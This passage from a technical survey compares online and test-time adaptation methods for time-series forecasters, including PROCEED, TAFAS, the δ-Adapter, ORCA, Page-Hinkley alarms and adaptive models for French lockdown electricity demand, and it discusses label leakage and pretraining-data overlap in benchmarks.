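2. One small network summarizes this example as a list of features, and another summarizes the current input window. Each averages its features over all variables. The difference between the two lists is the estimated drift.
3. A third network turns the estimated drift into two lists of coefficients for each layer of the forecaster. It multiplies the weight in row i and column j by the ith coefficient of one list and the jth of the other.
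4. The forecaster makes its forecast with the adjusted weights, then discards the adjustment.

The coefficients keep the method small. A direct mapping from 100 features to a million weights would need 100 million parameters. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, PROCEED produces 1,024 coefficients instead of 262,144 weight changes.

Before the online phase, PROCEED uses historical data to learn how to map drift to weight changes. Zhao and Shen shuffle the examples so that consecutive batches come from different times, which creates many artificial drifts, such as from a January evening to a July morning. During the online phase, only the forecaster continues to learn. Zhao and Shen reason that next year's data may be new even though the change that leads to them resembles earlier changes. In a plot of the learned features for ETTm1, many online windows lay outside the range of the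 training data, but far fewer of the differences between windows did.

A wrong estimate affects only one forecast, because the adjustment doesn't carry over to the next. But PROCEED can respond early only to changes visible in the inputs. If a new night tariff starts at midnight, the input window at 23:00 contains no sign of it. Zhao and Shen's proof that the adjustment can reduce the error assumes that the adjustment moves the weights closer to the best ones, so it doesn't show that PROCEED does this.

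They tested PROCEED without leakage on five data sets. The table gives the MSE for two of the three forecasters they used, averaged over horizons of 24, 48 and 96.

| Data | TCN, fixed | TCN, gradient descent | TCN, PROCEED | PatchTST, fixed | PatchTST, gradient descent | PatchTST, PROCEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 4.44 | 4.64 | 4.29 | 4.39 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| ETTm1 | 1.78 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
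| Weather | 7.20 | 1.34 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ECL | 58.2 | 8.63 | 7.43 | 5.06 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Traffic | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

PROCEED reduced the error by 42% for the TCN, 10% for PatchTST and 13% for iTransformer compared with fixed models. Much of this reduction comes from the ordinary gradient step, since removing the proactive adjustment raised the error by only 4.9% for PatchTST and 7.3% for iTransformer. For PatchTST, basing the adjustment on the current window alone, instead of on the change estimated from the difference between windows, raised the error by 6.5%, more than removing the adjustment entirely.

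Choosing a better forecaster often helped more than updating a weaker one. A fixed PatchTST had a lower average error than a TCN with online gradient descent on all five data sets. This comparison favors PatchTST because it received 512 past values as input, while the TCN received 60.

Implementation details can also matter more than the update rule. With delayed gradient steps on ECL at horizon 24, FSNet had an error of about 50 in Lau and colleagues' experiments and 6.1 in Zhao and Shen's. Zhao and Shen added a step that rescales each input window using its mean and spread, then reverses the scaling in the forecast. This probably explains much of the difference, because it removes changes in the level of demand that the model would otherwise have to learn.

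### Which later results still include leakage

Papers have adopted the correction unevenly. Hong and colleagues define each update by the single observation that has just arrived, and Zhan and colleagues compare methods under delayed feedback. Huang and colleagues discuss the delay in their introduction, but their main comparison releases each full window one step after the forecast, which leaks 95 of the 96 values at horizon 96.

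The 2026 comparison that introduced NatSR also appears to keep the older setting. Urettini and colleagues cite PROCEED as a solution to the delay, but they follow Pham and colleagues' setup, and their algorithm trains on each input and its target in the same step, without a waiting period. The scores support this reading. When the horizon increases from 24 to 48, the error of online gradient descent stays the same or falls slightly on five of the six data sets tested at both horizons. In Zhao and Shen's tests without leakage, the mean absolute error of a TCN with gradient descent rises on all five data sets, by 6% to 38%.

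NatSR's lead at horizons 24 and 48 is therefore weak evidence about real forecasts that far ahead. The tests that removed parts of NatSR and FSNet also used horizon 24, so they may show which parts help a model fit leaked values.

The results at horizon 1 are still valid. NatSR still leads on the same five data sets, but only by 2% to 5% over the next-best method, compared with 7% to 20% at horizon 24. It also still has the highest error on ECL and Traffic, so leakage doesn't explain those failures. Experience replay beats online gradient descent on all seven data sets, by 4% to 14%. FSNet's advantage over gradient descent is less consistent. On ETTh1, its error is 28% lower at horizon 24 but 6% higher at horizon 1, which suggests that its fast adapters benefited from the leaked values.

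## Experiments on updating few weights or none

Most of the methods above update a whole network and use small or averaged steps to limit the damage an update can do. An operator can instead freeze most of the weights and update only a small added part, called an adapter, or update no weights and rely entirely on the data in the model's lookback window. Later data then can't overwrite the frozen weights, but the forecaster can follow only changes that the adapter or the window can represent.

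### Input normalization

Reversible instance normalization (RevIN), which Taesung Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022, subtracts the mean of each lookback window from its values and divides them by the window's standard deviation. The network forecasts in these units, and RevIN then reverses both steps to convert the forecast back to the original scale. For example, a network could learn that demand moves halfway back to its recent mean at the next step.

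| Change in the data | Window mean | Standard deviation | Latest reading | Normalized reading | Forecast | Expected next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1 | 105 | 105 |
| Level rises by 100 | 200 | 10 | 210 | 1 | 205 | 205 |
| All values double | 200 | 20 | 220 | 1 | 210 | 210 |
| Demand now overshoots the mean | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1 | 105 | 95 |

The old weights still give the right forecast after a change in level or scale. But if the relation between successive readings changes, the network receives the same input as before and makes the same forecast, which is now wrong by 10.

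Normalization also lags behind shifts. With a window of 96 half-hourly readings, if the series jumped from 100 to 200 twelve readings ago, the window mean has risen only to 112.5. A single faulty reading of 2,000 in a window with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 raises the standard deviation to about 193, so ordinary fluctuations reach the network at about a twentieth of their usual size. But the faulty reading leaves the window after two days and has no further effect, whereas an outlier that enters Adam's averages can slow later updates for weeks.

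The network also loses information about the absolute level. If a fuse limits a home to 10 kilowatts, a window close to that limit can look the same as one far below it.

### SOLID: retraining the last layer for each forecast

A network's errors can average zero overall and still be consistently too high or too low under particular conditions. In *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Autoformer, a transformer, on illness records. Its errors averaged zero over the whole series but not at two points they examined in the seasonal cycle.

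Chen and colleagues' method, SOLID, adapts the network separately for each forecast. It collects earlier examples from similar conditions, such as a nearby date or the same point in the cycle. It then takes a few gradient steps on these examples, updating only the prediction layer, the final linear layer that turns the network's internal features into a forecast. These steps are noisy because there are few matching examples, so Chen and colleagues limit both the number of steps and the number of weights they update.

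The researchers tested SOLID with seven forecasters on eight data sets. They also measured how strongly each forecaster's errors on the training data depended on the conditions. SOLID reduced the error by an average of 8.7% to 15.1% where this dependence was strong, and by 0.3% to 6.3% elsewhere. The extra computation took about 20% more time. An operator can easily calculate the dependence before deployment to decide whether SOLID is worth using.

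### TAFAS: adapters that learn from partly observed targets

TAFAS, which HyunGi Kim and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the whole forecaster fixed and places one adapter before it and another after it. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives the output adapter, for each variable, as

adapted forecast = forecast + tanh(α) × (W × forecast + b)

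For a 96-step forecast, W is a 96 × 96 matrix, so the correction for one step can depend on the forecast for any other step. The vector b adds an offset at each step, and α is a learned gate. The factor tanh(α) lies between −1 and 1, but W and b are unbounded, so the correction is too.

TAFAS handles consecutive forecasts in batches and bases the batch size on the main cycle in the data. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* found 97 forecasts to be the most common size, which is one more than the number of 15-minute readings in a day. For each batch, TAFAS does the following:

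1. It makes the forecasts with the current adapters.
2. Once the first 96 values of the first forecast have arrived, it updates the adapters on those values and on the latest earlier batch whose targets are complete.
3. It recomputes the forecasts and replaces the parts that still lie in the future.

The partly observed target gives TAFAS earlier feedback than a complete one would. But by the time of the update, the same 96 readings are also in the lookback window of the newest forecast. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* compared the revised first forecast with the last forecast in the batch, which had used the readings only as input, on the future steps that both cover. The revised forecast was generally less accurate, so an operator who needs the best current forecast can make a new one instead.

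The same study then restricted TAFAS to complete targets. With five forecasters on ETTh1, this changed the error by at most about half a percent for horizons up to 336 steps, and by up to 2.5% at 720 steps. The stricter rule delays learning considerably at long horizons. A batch of 97 forecasts, each 720 steps long, takes 816 readings to complete, which is eight and a half days of 15-minute data.

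### PETSA and DynaTTA: smaller adapters and variable strength

An adapter with a full matrix can have more weights than the forecaster it corrects. For the seven ETT variables and a horizon of 720, TAFAS has 3.7 million trainable weights, about 26 times as many as DLinear, one of the forecasters it corrects. DLinear consists mainly of two linear maps from 96 inputs to 720 outputs and has about 140,000 weights, which stay fixed.

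PETSA, which Medeiros and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the full matrices with products of thin ones. A 720-by-720 matrix has 518,400 entries, while two rank-16 factors have 23,040 in total. PETSA updates its adapters from the same mixture of partial and complete targets as TAFAS, but it also varies its gate and adds a loss that compares frequencies.

*Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* proposes an even smaller adapter, FAC, which adjusts the strength and timing of each frequency separately. The table shows some of the paper's MSE results for DLinear, with all updates using only complete targets.

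| Data and horizon | Fixed DLinear | TAFAS | PETSA | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 96 | 0.470 | 0.462 | 0.461 | 0.455 |
| ETTh1, 720 | 0.712 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.689 |
| ETTh2, 96 | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.229 |
| ETTh2, 720 | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.383 |
| ETTm1, 96 | 0.372 | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.347 |
| Exchange rates, 336 | 0.328 | 0.305 | 0.315 | 0.299 |

At horizon 720 on the ETT series, TAFAS has 3.7 million trainable weights, PETSA about 110,000, and FAC about 11,500, so most of TAFAS's weights contribute little. This is likely because the errors of different variables often share a simple structure, as *DBCM* (2026) observes, which makes a separate full matrix for every variable wasteful. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* lets the corrections for different variables influence one another. With DLinear, its error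 was on average 4.5% lower than TAFAS's over six data sets.

DynaTTA, by Grover and Etemad (2025), varies the strength of adaptation instead of the number of weights. It estimates in real time how far the data have shifted and sets the adaptation rate and the gates accordingly. This avoids choosing a single rate in advance, but an outlier can also raise the estimate. In a 2026 comparison on pretrained forecasters, described below, DynaTTA increased the squared error by 1.5% on average.

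### The δ-Adapter: a limit on the total correction

Clipping limits each update, but many updates in the same direction can still move a model a long way. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Forecast After the Forecast*, limit the total correction instead. Their δ-Adapter consists of small networks that make one or both of these changes:

new input = input + δ × A(input)

new forecast = forecast + δ × B(forecast, input)

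Every output of A and B lies between −1 and 1, so the correction can change each value by at most δ in the standardized units of the data. Liang and colleagues set δ to 0.1, or 0.01 for the ETT series. No sequence of outliers can push the output correction past this limit. But if a lasting change leaves the fixed forecaster one standard deviation too low, an output correction with δ = 0.1 can remove only a tenth of the error. The effect of an input correction on the forecast has no such fixed limit, because it depends on how sensitive the forecaster is to its input.

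Liang and colleagues prove that a small enough correction reduces squared error if it points, on average, in the direction of the forecaster's errors. For example, if forecasts are 0.3 too low on average and B always equals 1, the best δ is 0.3, and any δ between 0 and 0.6 helps. The result assumes that the relation between correction and error still holds when the operator uses the adapter, but drift can change that relation.

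The adapters first learn from historical data while the forecaster stays fixed, and they can keep learning online from the most recent usable example. With TTM, a small pretrained forecaster, either adapter alone reduced the MSE by 1% to 7% on six data sets. Part of this gain probably comes from fitting the series rather than following drift, because the adapters learned from data that TTM had not used.

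The reported gains for Sundial, another pretrained forecaster, are much larger and don't fit the stated limits. On ETTm2, the output adapter reduced the MSE from 0.348 to 0.254, which lowers the root mean squared error by 0.086, but a correction of at most 0.01 per value can lower it by at most 0.01. The experiment must have used a different limit or scale, or the table contains an error.

### When TAFAS raises the error

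Liang and colleagues also ran SOLID and TAFAS without label leakage. TAFAS increased iTransformer's MSE on six of eight data sets, for example from 0.388 to 0.448 on ETTh2, and reduced it on none. TAFAS did reduce the MSE of Autoformer, an older forecaster with larger errors, on six of the eight. The combined δ-Adapter reduced the MSE in all 24 comparisons, by 1% to 17%.

*Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* reports that TAFAS instead reduced iTransformer's error on ETTh2 at all four horizons, by 1% to 7%. Both studies excluded future targets, so leakage doesn't explain the disagreement. Whether this adapter helps apparently depends on the learning rate, the update schedule or another implementation detail. An operator would need to test it on past data from the same series before switching it on.

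### Pretrained forecasters: adaptation through the input

A pretrained forecaster is a network trained once on a large collection of series from many fields. It then forecasts a new series from a window of recent readings without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. If a household's evening peak has moved by three hours, the new pattern appears in the window, so the forecast can change without changing the weights. Once the pattern leaves the window, the model retains nothing of it. A window of 520 half-hourly readings, the length used in two of the studies below, covers about 11 days.

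These models are a strong baseline for any online method. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasters on 100 tasks. Chronos-2, a pretrained model from Amazon, had a mean absolute scaled error (MASE) 35.5% lower than a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. The reduction was 23.7% for CatBoost, which learns a separate model for each task, and 16.4% for an ensemble of statistical models. The comparison didn't include forecasters that update online.

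Giving Chronos-2 extra inputs that vary over time, such as prices or weather, reduced its quantile error by about a tenth on 42 tasks that included them.

### ELF: a linear forecaster beside the pretrained one

Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, leave both the weights and the inputs of the pretrained model alone. Their method, ELF, trains a linear forecaster on the incoming series and averages the two forecasts. Every 200 steps it does the following:

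1. It adds the new examples to the linear regression and solves for the best weights directly, without gradient steps. It discards the highest frequencies to reduce the computation.
2. It computes a slow weight for the two forecasters from all their past losses, using exponential weighting.
3. It computes a fast weight in the same way from recent losses only.
4. It combines the fast and slow weights according to how well each has worked so far.

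The regression gives every past example equal weight, so it doesn't forget old data but follows drift slowly, as Bennett and Clarkson's simulations of equal weighting showed. ELF responds faster by changing the balance between the two forecasters. Even that response takes time, since 200 half-hourly steps last more than four days.

Lee and colleagues tested ELF with five pretrained forecasters on nine data sets at horizons of 30, 96 and 336. ELF lowered the MASE in all 129 reported combinations, but the size of the gain varied greatly. At horizon 96, it reduced TTM's MASE on ETTh1 from 1.081 to 1.067 and a small Chronos model's MASE on weather data from 1.697 to 1.159. An ELF update took 0.38 seconds on two processors. Online fine-tuning of TTM took about 2,500 times as long and was less accurate on the ETT series.

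Much of ELF's gain probably comes from learning the particular series. In an example with Chronos on ETTh1, the weight on the pretrained forecaster tended to decline over time for most variables, as the linear forecaster was fitted to more data. But for one variable it rose quickly after an apparent shift, so the weighting also responds to drift.

### ORCA: learning when the pretrained model is wrong

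Customers who buy forecasts from a pretrained model over the internet can see only the model's inputs and outputs. ELF works under this restriction, but it doesn't account for how the model's errors depend on the situation. *Learning the Context of Errors* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ORCA, which learns to predict the error from the lookback window and the model's forecast.

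The predictor is linear because the errors are noisy. ORCA stores the 3,000 most recent examples whose targets are complete, and once per horizon it trains on random samples that favor newer ones. A penalty keeps the new corrections close to those of the previous version. A final step compares the recent average errors of the original and corrected forecasts and sets the weight of the corrected one to

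1/(1 + exp((corrected error − original error)/0.1))

If the original error is 0.50 and the corrected error is 0.45, the correction's weight is 62%. If the corrected error rises to 0.70, the weight falls to 12%, so a failing correction soon loses most of its influence.

Dai and colleagues tested ORCA on eight data sets with five models released in 2025 or 2026. ORCA reduced the MSE, averaged over three horizons, in 36 of the 40 combinations of model and data set. The changes ranged from a 21.2% reduction to a 3.3% increase.

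| Pretrained forecaster | Average reduction in MSE |
|---|---|
| TiRex | 8.4% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 7.7% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 6.1% |
| Chronos-2 | 5.4% |
| Sundial | 3.8% |

ORCA's choice of inputs mattered more than its safeguards. On six of the data sets, a version that used both the window and the forecast reduced the error by 6.5%. A version that used only past errors increased the error by 0.7%, and one that used all three inputs reduced it by 6.1%. Without the final weighting step, ORCA still reduced the error by 5.2%.

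If the pretrained models were simply lagging behind a moving level, their recent errors should have helped predict the next ones. They didn't, which suggests that the models already remove most of this lag by reading recent history. The remaining errors recur in particular situations, and a correction can learn this pattern even if the process is stationary.

### How much online correction adds

*Think Before You Forecast* found that the other adapters helped pretrained models much less. It tested them on six pretrained models and six data sets, with four horizons and three random seeds, or 432 cases in all. The table gives the average change in error compared with the fixed model.

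| Method | Squared error | Absolute error | Cases with lower squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLID | +1.9% | +5.5% | 2 |
| TAFAS | +0.2% | +4.2% | 166 |
| DynaTTA | +1.5% | +6.7% | 112 |
| δ-Adapter, input only | −1.9% | +1.3% | 251 |
| δ-Adapter, output only | −0.6% | +1.7% | 212 |
| δ-Adapter, both | −0.8% | +4.9% | 189 |
| Weighted average of 80 forecasts | −6.4% | −1.2% | 420 |

All the adapters in the table increased the absolute error, so an operator who judges forecasts by that measure would have done better without them. The δ-Adapter's lower squared error therefore comes from reducing some large errors while increasing typical ones.

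The weighted average in the last row is the paper's own method and makes no updates during the test. It combines 80 forecasts, produced from altered inputs, bounded corrections and similar past episodes, using weights learned beforehand. Its gain is about the same as ORCA's average of 6.3%, although the two studies used different models and data. Learning about a series before deployment may therefore provide much of the apparent benefit of online correction.

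Daojun Liang is the lead author of both this paper and the one that introduced the δ-Adapter, so neither is an independent test of the older methods. The results still fit the view in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) that adaptation needs firm controls, because noise and temporary fluctuations can make updates unstable. For strong pretrained forecasters, it seems realistic to expect a carefully designed correction to reduce squared error by about 4% to 8%, but a poorly matched one can easily make forecasts worse.

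### Overlap between pretraining and test data

A pretrained model may already have been trained on the test series or closely related ones. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* traced the data behind 22 such models. Of the 401 data sets it identified, only 6% had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. Some developers have trained on the ETT series, which many of the adaptation results are based on.

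A model that saw the test series during pretraining starts with an unrealistically low error. This can leave an adapter less to correct and exaggerate the advantage of fixed pretrained weights over a network that learns online from scratch. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, Sundial had the lowest error without adaptation on four of eight data sets and gained least from ORCA. It may be a better model for those series or it may have seen similar data during pretraining, and the results don't show which.

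Even when the test series is excluded from training, a fixed model can seem to adapt to a new event because it learned the event's shape from other series. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* trained two versions of a small transformer to forecast the S&P 500 stock index in 2020, without using that index for training. One version was trained on seven other stock indices up to December 2019, and the other on the same seven up to December 2020. Until the start of May, a period that includes the pandemic crash, the mean absolute error was about 217 for the earlier cutoff and 190 for the later one. Afterward, the two errors were almost equal.

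Benchmarks can reduce the problem but not remove it. Lee and colleagues left out TimesFM's results on Traffic and ECL because its developers had trained on both. Shchur and colleagues ask developers to report any overlap, then replace the affected scores with those of an older model that has no overlap. The reported overlap was 28% of tasks for Moirai 2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and zero for Chronos-2. This method relies on honest and complete reports, and it doesn't cover related series from the same period. A test that uses only data recorded after every model's training cutoff would avoid both kinds of overlap.

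### Do fixed weights solve forgetting?

Fixed weights preserve everything the forecaster learned before deployment, including patterns that no longer hold. After a household switches to a heat pump, the fixed network still applies the old relation between temperature and demand, and the adapter has to cancel it on every cold day.

What an adapter can correct depends on its inputs. Suppose the network forecasts demand of 100 on both frosty and mild evenings, but demand is now 150 on frosty evenings and still 100 on mild ones. An adapter that receives only the forecast has to make the same correction on both. If the two kinds of evening are equally common, its best correction is 25, which leaves an error of 25 each time. An adapter that also receives the temperature can add 50 on frosty evenings and nothing on mild ones, if its limit allows a correction that large.

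The adapter can forget what it has learned. TAFAS keeps updating on recent batches, so a summer of updates can overwrite the correction for the heat pump. ORCA's 3,000 stored examples cover about two months of half-hourly data, so they don't include the previous winter. ELF's regression retains the influence of all past data, but a single set of linear weights is used for every regime. Fixed weights therefore prevent forgetting only of patterns learned before deployment. For anything learned later, there is still a tradeoff between following new data and keeping old patterns, though a mistake in a small or bounded adapter can do less damage.

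None of these experiments measured forgetting directly, because they report only average error over the test period. A direct test would train the adapter on a new regime, keep updating it through a second one, and then measure its error when the first regime returns.

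## Recorded workloads and live systems: when to update and what it gained

An operator can choose when to update a model, as well as limit how far each update can move it. Operators usually update after every observation, on a fixed timetable, or only after an alarm.

With half-hourly readings, updating after every observation means 17,520 updates a year, many of them in quiet periods. Updating monthly takes only 12 and gives the operator time to check each new version, but an outdated model stays in use for an average of about 15 days after a change. Updating when an alarm goes off can avoid both the delay and the unnecessary updates, if the alarm goes off soon after real changes and rarely at other times.

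Skipping updates also lowers the effective learning rate per observation. One gradient step at learning rate η every eight observations moves the parameters about as far as eight steps at η/8, but with eight times the noise variance, because it uses one gradient instead of averaging eight. Comparing schedules at the same η is therefore partly a comparison of learning rates.

Scheduled retraining can be quite infrequent for global models, which learn from many series at once. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that retraining them less often did not make their forecasts less consistent over time, and could cut computing costs by up to 75% without loss of accuracy. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) compares continuous, periodic and no retraining for ten global models.

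### The Page-Hinkley test by hand

The Page-Hinkley test, which goes back to a 1954 paper by Ewan Page, detects a lasting rise in forecast errors. After each observation, the program does the following:

1. It takes the size of the latest forecast error.
2. It subtracts the usual average error and a small allowance.
3. It adds the result to a running score, and resets the score to zero if it is negative.
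4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, then starts again from zero.

The test normally calculates the average from the errors so far. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example below fixes the average at 10 and uses an allowance of 2. Reading 3 is an outlier, and a new regime begins at reading 7. The score in the table is not reset after an alarm.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
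|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 9 | 13 | 30 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 20 | 18 | 21 | 19 |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 19 | 17 | 13 | 12 | 20 | 26 | 35 | 42 |

A threshold of 15 causes a false alarm at the outlier. A threshold of 25 avoids this and detects the new regime at its second reading, while a threshold of 40 detects it at the fourth.

Over a longer period, a higher threshold adds little delay relative to the number of false alarms it prevents. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the allowance is half a standard deviation, a standard approximation gives these averages for a lasting rise of one standard deviation.

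| Threshold, in standard deviations | Readings between false alarms | Readings needed to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 12 |
| 8 | 19,100 | 16 |

Every four extra readings of delay, or two hours of half-hourly data, make false alarms seven to nine times rarer. At the highest threshold, they occur about once every 13 months. Real systems have false alarms more often because forecast errors tend to come in runs. If demand is unexpectedly high at 18:00, it is probably still unexpectedly high at 18:30, and both errors raise the score. A single error ten standard deviations above average would also set off an alarm at any of these thresholds.

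*Black-Mamba* (Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta, 2026) reduces the effect of outliers by multiplying the old score by a factor below 1 before adding the latest error signal. With a factor of 0.9, a constant signal can raise the score to at most ten times the signal's size, so weak drift may never cause an update, however long it lasts. On seven simulated streams with drift, the rule made 52% as many updates as continuous updating and achieved 98.9% of continuous updating's reduction in squared error.

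On seven of the eight recorded series, the fixed model and both update schedules had the same average error to three decimals. On the eighth, exchange rates, continuous updating had a squared error 1.8% higher than the selective rule's at a horizon of 720, although the selective rule updated at only 9% of steps.

### AdaptLSTM on cloud workloads

In *AdaptLSTM*, Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) tested an alarm on workloads recorded on Alibaba's cloud servers. The main data set contains eight days of processor, memory, disk and network use on 301 machines. An LSTM forecasts the next four minutes from the previous twelve.

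The detector compares the average of up to 20 recent errors with the model's average error on earlier validation data. If the recent average is higher, the program takes one Adam step with a learning rate of 0.0001. It then clears the list of errors and collects at least five new ones before it can update again. Miao and colleagues take only one step because several steps on the same batch caused overfitting.

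The experiments added artificial drift to the test period, for example by multiplying the values by 1.5 from the midpoint onward. Across four kinds of drift, updating at every step reduced the mean absolute error by 5.5%, and AdaptLSTM reduced it by 3.1%. In ten repeated runs, AdaptLSTM achieved 54% of the error reduction from updating at every step, with 20% of the computation by the paper's count. It achieved about 70% under sudden drift but only 36% under gradual drift, where its alarms often came 30 to 50 steps late.

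The 20% is a nominal figure from a setting that selects a fifth of the machines after each alarm, but the gradient step still uses all of them. In a timed run, AdaptLSTM made 12% as many updates as constant updating, but each update took more than four times as long, so updating time fell by 45% and total running time by 25%.

For a model this small, the cost of updating may hardly matter. Miao and colleagues estimate that forecasting for 10,000 machines would cost $1,165 a year with constant updating and $412 with AdaptLSTM. But at their assumed workload and hardware speed, a day's calculations with constant updating would take a twentieth of a second, which works out to about one cent a year.

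The table compares schedules by mean absolute error. The container data come from the same company and have much larger artificial drift.

| Schedule | Machines, gradual | Machines, sudden | Containers, gradual | Containers, sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.1699 | 0.1776 | 0.0329 | 0.1289 |
| Page-Hinkley alarm | 0.1700 | 0.1772 | 0.0442 | 0.0722 |
| Every 8 steps | 0.1665 | 0.1684 | 0.0235 | 0.0383 |
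| Every 5 steps | 0.1662 | 0.1670 | 0.0208 | 0.0347 |
| AdaptLSTM alarm | 0.1678 | 0.1674 | 0.0159 | 0.0261 |
| Every step | 0.1639 | 0.1641 | 0.0147 | 0.0182 |

On the machine data, updating on a fixed schedule worked about as well as updating after alarms, as AdaptLSTM does. Updating every eight steps gave a lower error than AdaptLSTM in three of the four drift scenarios, with a similar number of updates. In another test in the same paper, AdaptLSTM had a lower error than a fixed schedule in all four scenarios. The differences in both tests were around 1% or less. Alarms helped more on the container data, where about 31 updates after alarms gave an error 32% lower than 37 scheduled updates under sudden drift.

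AdaptLSTM's alarm also went off 35 times on the machine data without artificial drift, compared with 36 to 42 times with it. Its threshold is the average validation error, and ordinary variation often pushes the error above that level, so on these data the method works much like updating on an irregular schedule. Raising the threshold by 10% reduced the number of updates under sudden drift from 36 to 24 and increased the error from 0.1679 to 0.1708. With a 30% increase, the model updated only three times and did no better than a fixed model.

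The Page-Hinkley alarm went off only once in each machine scenario, mainly because of its settings. Sudden drift raised the fixed model's error by about 0.025, so with an allowance of 0.005, the score takes about 100 of the test's 301 steps to reach the threshold of 2. The detector would have reacted sooner with a lower threshold, but Miao and colleagues report that this caused false alarms before the drift. They conclude that such detectors suit classification better than forecasting.

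On the container data without artificial drift, AdaptLSTM's alarm never went off, yet updating at every step reduced the error from 0.031 to 0.014. Miao and colleagues consider the lack of alarms correct because the data were stable, but an alarm that responds only to rising errors can't detect a model that was poor from the start.

### Waiting for enough data to retrain

After an alarm, an operator who retrains immediately has too little data from the new regime, while one who waits keeps using an outdated model. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, propose a test called CALIPER that decides when to retrain from the new data alone. It assumes that similar states of a system usually lead to similar next states. After each observation, CALIPER does the following:

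1. It weights earlier observations since the alarm by exp(−θ × distance), where distance measures how much each one differs from the current state. A larger θ concentrates the weight on the most similar observations.
2. It calculates the effective number of similar observations at the largest θ, which is (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights). If this number is too small for the number of variables, it waits.
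3. For several values of θ, it fits a weighted linear regression, predicts the next observation and adds the error to a running total for that θ.
4. It starts retraining if the total error never rises from one θ to the next larger one.

A pass means that concentrating on similar states doesn't make forecasts worse. This is a useful sign for nonlinear systems, but a noisy linear series may never pass, however much data arrives. A regression on all of its data already has the right form, so using fewer observations only adds noise.

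Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with retraining on a fixed number of observations (128, 512 or 2,048), using data from human motion, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and chaotic systems. No fixed size was best on every data set. For a small neural network, 512 observations gave the best result on the chemical plant and the worst on human motion. CALIPER usually had the lowest or second-lowest error without being tuned for each data set.

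They also compared CALIPER with online gradient descent. On human motion, the small network had a mean squared error of 7.1 with CALIPER and 413 with online updates. An error that large suggests the online learner had become unstable, so a lower learning rate or a limit on the update might have removed much of the gap. With a transformer, the errors were 11.0 with CALIPER and 22.1 with online updates. On the car data, the transformer did slightly better with online updates (1.87 against 1.95).

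### RG-TTA: update strength from past regimes

Kumar, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *RG-TTA*, vary the strength of updates according to how familiar the data are. RG-TTA receives batches of 750 readings and compares each with up to five stored batches. It combines differences in their distributions, variances and summary statistics into a similarity between 0 and 1, and sets the learning rate to

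η = 0.0003 × (1 + 0.67 × (1 − similarity))

The rate is therefore 0.0003 for a familiar batch and 0.0005 for a completely new one. RG-TTA then takes up to 25 gradient steps on the output layer, stopping early if the loss levels off. It can also go back to a stored model if the similarity is at least 0.75 and that model's loss on the new batch is more than 30% lower than the current model's.

RG-TTA reduced squared error by an average of 5.7% across four forecasters and 14 data sets compared with a fixed 20 steps per batch, but increased it by 4.5% on weather data. RG-TTA and its variants had a median squared error 27% lower than full retraining on all data so far, and ran 15 to 30 times faster. The lower error is probably due in part to full retraining giving outdated observations too much influence.

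Reusing old models contributed little. RG-TTA returned to a stored model on only 2% to 7% of batches from the ETT series, and never on a simulated series with recurring regimes. It keeps only the models from the last five batches, which cover about five months of hourly data, so last winter's model is gone before the next winter. Another weakness is that the learning rule raises η for a batch full of faulty readings, because such a batch also looks unfamiliar.

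### French electricity demand in lockdown

France's lockdown in March 2020 changed electricity demand within days. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) used recorded national demand to test how well adaptive forecasting methods would have performed.

The basic forecaster was a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up separate curves for the effects of temperature, time of year and other inputs. The inputs included demand one day and one week earlier, so even a fixed GAM received some recent information. Each half hour of the day had its own model, trained on data from January 2012 to August 2019.

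A few weeks of lockdown data weren't enough to re-estimate every curve in the GAM, so Obst and colleagues kept the curves' shapes fixed and used a Kalman filter to rescale them, which left about ten numbers to track. One version of the filter assumed a slow drift estimated from earlier years. Another also included a break on March 16, which temporarily raised the gain. In a separate method, they updated the old GAM with 50 to 100 gradient steps on the available lockdown data. Finally, they combined up to 12 forecasts by expert weighting.

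The table gives the average percentage error. The last period includes the end of the lockdown in May.

| Method | September 1 to March 15 | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, no drift | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, slow drift | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, slow drift and break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
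| Gradient steps on lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
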